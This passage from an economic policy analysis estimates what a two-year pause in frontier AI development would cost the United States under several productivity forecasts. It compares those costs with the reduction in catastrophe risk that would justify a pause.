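Häggström's second objection is that most people would refuse the gamble. He thinks most would probably turn down a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Bostrom allows for some caution by giving later years of life less value, but he doesn't measure what people want. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

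Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire. Developers might move to less cooperative countries, or governments might exempt military AI. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and make progress afterward dangerously fast. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

The chance that a pause lasts much longer than planned also affects its economic cost. If a planned two-year pause has a 10 percent chance of lasting 20 years, its expected length is 3.8 years (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20). A cost estimate that assumes a two-year delay leaves out nearly half of the expected delay.

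## A two-year delay priced with each figure

Forecasts of AI's benefits are easier to compare when they are used to estimate the cost of the same pause. A two-year pause would cost an economy the size of the United States' an estimated $11 billion to $686 billion a year, depending on the forecast and on how much of the gain needs newer models. These estimates assume that the pause ends on time and that its start causes no slump.

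### GDP and the four rates

US GDP was at an annual rate of $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. Four more quarters of growth brought it to about $33 trillion. In the last of those quarters it grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, including inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

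The four quarters of GDP in this calculation average $32.2 trillion, which is consistent with government debt figures. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* that a public debt of $32.2 trillion equaled 100.03 percent of GDP for the fiscal year that ended in September.

The four forecasts are given here as yearly gains in TFP, so they leave out output that comes from buying more equipment. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent over ten years is 0.066 points a year. The mid-range estimate is 0.5 points, the midpoint of the OECD economists' range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the United States. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points of labor productivity correspond to roughly 1.0 point of TFP.

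The fourth rate, 1.3 percentage points, comes from the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario. Korinek and colleagues put TFP growth in the year to 2030 at 2.3 percent in that scenario and 1.0 percent without AI. Because the gain speeds up, its average since mid-2026 is below 0.9 points, so 1.3 may be too high for a pause that begins in 2027.

### One case step by step

The loss is the frontier share times the yearly gain times the length of the delay. With the OECD rate and a frontier share of 50 percent, the calculation runs as follows:

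1. AI adds 0.5 percent of GDP a year, or $165 billion.
2. Half of that, $82.5 billion, depends on newer models.
3. The pause delays this half by two years, so output ends up 2 × $82.5 billion = $165 billion a year lower, or 0.5 percent of GDP.
4. In its first year the pause has cost only one year of progress, so the loss is $82.5 billion. If the economy never catches up, it then loses $165 billion in each of the next nine years, and the ten-year total is about $1.57 trillion.
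5. If the economy catches up evenly within three years of the pause ending, the loss falls to $110 billion in the third year, $55 billion in the fourth and zero in the fifth. The total is then about $413 billion.

The table gives the results for all four rates, with dollar amounts in billions.

| Forecast (points a year) | Frontier share | Yearly loss, % of GDP | Yearly loss, $ billion | Ten-year total if the economy catches up | Ten-year total if it never does |
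|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (0.066) | 25% | 0.03 | 11 | 27 | 103 |
| | 50% | 0.07 | 22 | 54 | 207 |
| | 80% | 0.11 | 35 | 87 | 331 |
| OECD economists (0.5) | 25% | 0.25 | 83 | 206 | 784 |
| | 50% | 0.50 | 165 | 413 | 1,568 |
| | 80% | 0.80 | 264 | 660 | 2,508 |
| Goldman Sachs (1.0) | 25% | 0.50 | 165 | 413 | 1,568 |
| | 50% | 1.00 | 330 | 825 | 3,135 |
| | 80% | 1.60 | 528 | 1,320 | 5,016 |
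| Substantial scenario (1.3) | 25% | 0.65 | 215 | 536 | 2,038 |
| | 50% | 1.30 | 429 | 1,073 | 4,076 |
| | 80% | 2.08 | 686 | 1,716 | 6,521 |

The yearly loss, divided among about 340 million Americans, is $32 a person in the first row and about $2,000 in the last. The choice of forecast affects the loss most, since the highest rate is 20 times the lowest. Raising the frontier share from 25 to 80 percent multiplies the loss by 3.2. Over ten years, a lag that never closes costs 3.8 times as much as one that closes within three years of the pause, and the losses continue after the ten years end.

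The totals assume GDP stays at $33 trillion and count a dollar lost in the tenth year the same as a dollar lost today. Economic growth would raise the later losses and discounting would lower them, so the two omissions partly cancel.

The yearly loss is proportional to the length of the delay. Gould and Bostock expect a 126-day lag from a 60-day waiting period. That is 17 percent of two years, so the $165 billion in the worked example becomes about $28 billion.

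Some rows are more plausible than others. Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of about 2023, so even a 25 percent share assumes that his forecast includes some benefit from later models.

A high forecast can also have a low frontier share. TIME reported an estimate by Anthropic's economists that current-generation models could add 1.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth if firms fully adopt them within a decade. That is more than Goldman's converted rate.

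Losses calculated from TFP are closer to the net loss than those calculated from GDP, though opponents of a pause could object that they are too small. In the substantial scenario, GDP grows 3.4 points faster than it would without AI. With a frontier share of 80 percent, that gives a loss of $1.8 trillion a year, compared with $686 billion using TFP. But much of the additional GDP comes from extra capital, whose cost the country would save. The TFP figure may still be somewhat low because investors normally earn more on capital than it costs to replace.

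Economic Policy's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites Goldman's prediction that AI will raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. With a frontier share of 50 percent, a two-year delay would reduce output by 0.7 percent, compared with 1 percent under Goldman's American forecast.

### When growth compounds

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario needs a different calculation because no single yearly rate describes its gains. AI's contribution roughly doubles in one year, from about 16 percent of GDP at the start of 2029 to 32 percent at the start of 2030. The simple formula adds the same gain every year to a fixed GDP, which is accurate enough when the gains are small.

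Suppose GDP would otherwise keep growing at the scenario's final rate of 15.4 percent a year, and a two-year pause would cut growth to 2 percent while it lasted. This assumes a frontier share of 1. Anthropic expects growth this fast would probably come from AI systems that improve themselves, which a frontier pause would stop.

The simple formula gives a loss of 13.4 × 2 = 26.8 percent of GDP, or $8.8 trillion a year. With compounding, the loss is

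1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.154)² = 0.22, or 22 percent

The percentage is smaller, but it applies to a growing economy. The loss rises from $9.6 trillion in the second year to $30 trillion in the tenth, when GDP would have reached $138 trillion without a pause. An estimate of $8.8 trillion a year would be less than a third of the tenth-year loss.

Some of this growth comes from additional capital. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent a year instead of 1.0 percent, so two years at the lower rate would leave TFP about 11 percent below where it would otherwise be.

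### Evidence that needs another step

Most of the commonly quoted figures on AI and productivity cannot go into the first table, because nobody has measured an input required for the calculation.

| Evidence | Result | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support assistant | 15% more issues resolved per hour | How much more agents would resolve with a newer model than with the present one |
| Consultants using GPT-4 | 25% faster on a shoe project, but less accurate on a business case | How much of consultants' work resembles each task |
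| METR's coding trials | Tasks took 19% longer with early-2025 AI, then an apparent 18% less time with later tools | A reliable result for current tools, and how much of the time saved becomes software that people use |
| Danish pay records | No average change in earnings above 2 to 3% | What share of any gain in output reaches workers' pay |
| Data center investment | About $840 billion a year | What the finished data centers are worth to users, and what the same workers and materials would otherwise produce |
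| Share prices in an investor's model of a pause | An immediate fall of 27.8%, or $20 trillion | How much of the fall reflects lost output, as opposed to panic and profits that would have come at customers' expense |

Estimating the cost of a delay from any of the three experiments also requires the tested work's share of the economy. If customer support made up 0.5 percent of GDP and the next model cut agents' hours by another 13 percent, delaying that model would cost 0.065 percent of GDP, or about $21 billion a year.

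Skipping the missing steps can make an estimate far too high or too low. The $20 trillion fall in share prices is about three times the largest ten-year total in the first table. Treating the Danish result as a measure of output would imply that a pause costs nothing.

### The fall in risk that would balance the loss

A pause could be worth its cost if it made a catastrophe less likely. At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million people in the United States would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 percentage point is therefore worth $34 trillion, slightly more than a year of US GDP.

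The lowest ten-year cost in the first table is $27 billion, based on Acemoglu's rate, a 25 percent frontier share and an economy that catches up after the delay. At that cost, the delay would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.0008 percentage points, or about 1 in 125,000. The highest is $6.5 trillion, based on the substantial scenario, an 80 percent share and an economy that never catches up. The delay would then have to lower the chance by 0.19 percentage points, or about 1 in 520, to break even.

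A permanent lag would keep costing money after the tenth year. Over 40 years, the highest yearly loss adds up to $27 trillion, which would take a fall of 0.8 points to justify. The rule from Jones's model, one sixth of a point for each percent of consumption, gives only 0.35 points for the same lag, because he applies the percentage to consumption of about $40,000 a person, while GDP is about $97,000 a person. A supporter who can justify 0.8 points therefore meets both thresholds.

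The share of the risk that a pause would have to remove depends on how high the risk is without one. For someone who puts that risk at 5 percent, a fall of 0.19 percentage points means removing about 4 percent of it. For someone who puts it at 0.1 percent, even removing the risk completely would not balance the highest ten-year total, though it would easily balance the lowest.

The calculation leaves out deaths that faster medical progress might prevent, which could matter more than lost output. If a pause delayed by two years a drug that would save 50,000 Americans a year, the 100,000 lives lost would be worth $1 trillion. Including them raises the fall in risk needed to justify the pause from 0.0008 to 0.03 percentage points in the lowest case, an almost 40-fold increase, but only from 0.19 to 0.22 in the highest. A small estimate of lost GDP therefore doesn't show that the total cost of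 a pause would be small.

Counting benefits that GDP does not measure would also raise the estimated cost. In the Stanford estimates, consumer surplus from generative AI grew by $67 billion over the past year. If half of that growth depended on newer models and would have continued at the same pace without a delay, a two-year delay would cost users another $67 billion a year. That is three times the loss calculated from Acemoglu's rate with the same frontier share, though some of the surplus may already be counted in GDP. Korinek and colleagues also assign no value to what people do with AI at home.

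Productivity studies can't be used to determine whether a pause would lower the risk at all. If safety researchers learned nothing useful, a pause might only postpone the danger, but even that would have some value. With a 5 percent risk, postponing the danger by two years gives each person an average of 0.1 more years of life (0.05 × 2), worth $25,000. For the whole country that is $8.5 trillion, more than the highest ten-year total but far less than the $170 trillion from removing the risk.

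A pause could also increase the risk, for instance by moving development to less careful companies abroad. If it had an even chance of lowering the risk by 1 point or raising it by 0.8, it would lower the risk by 0.1 points on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8). That reduction would offset the lowest loss even with the drug included, but only about half of the highest ten-year total.
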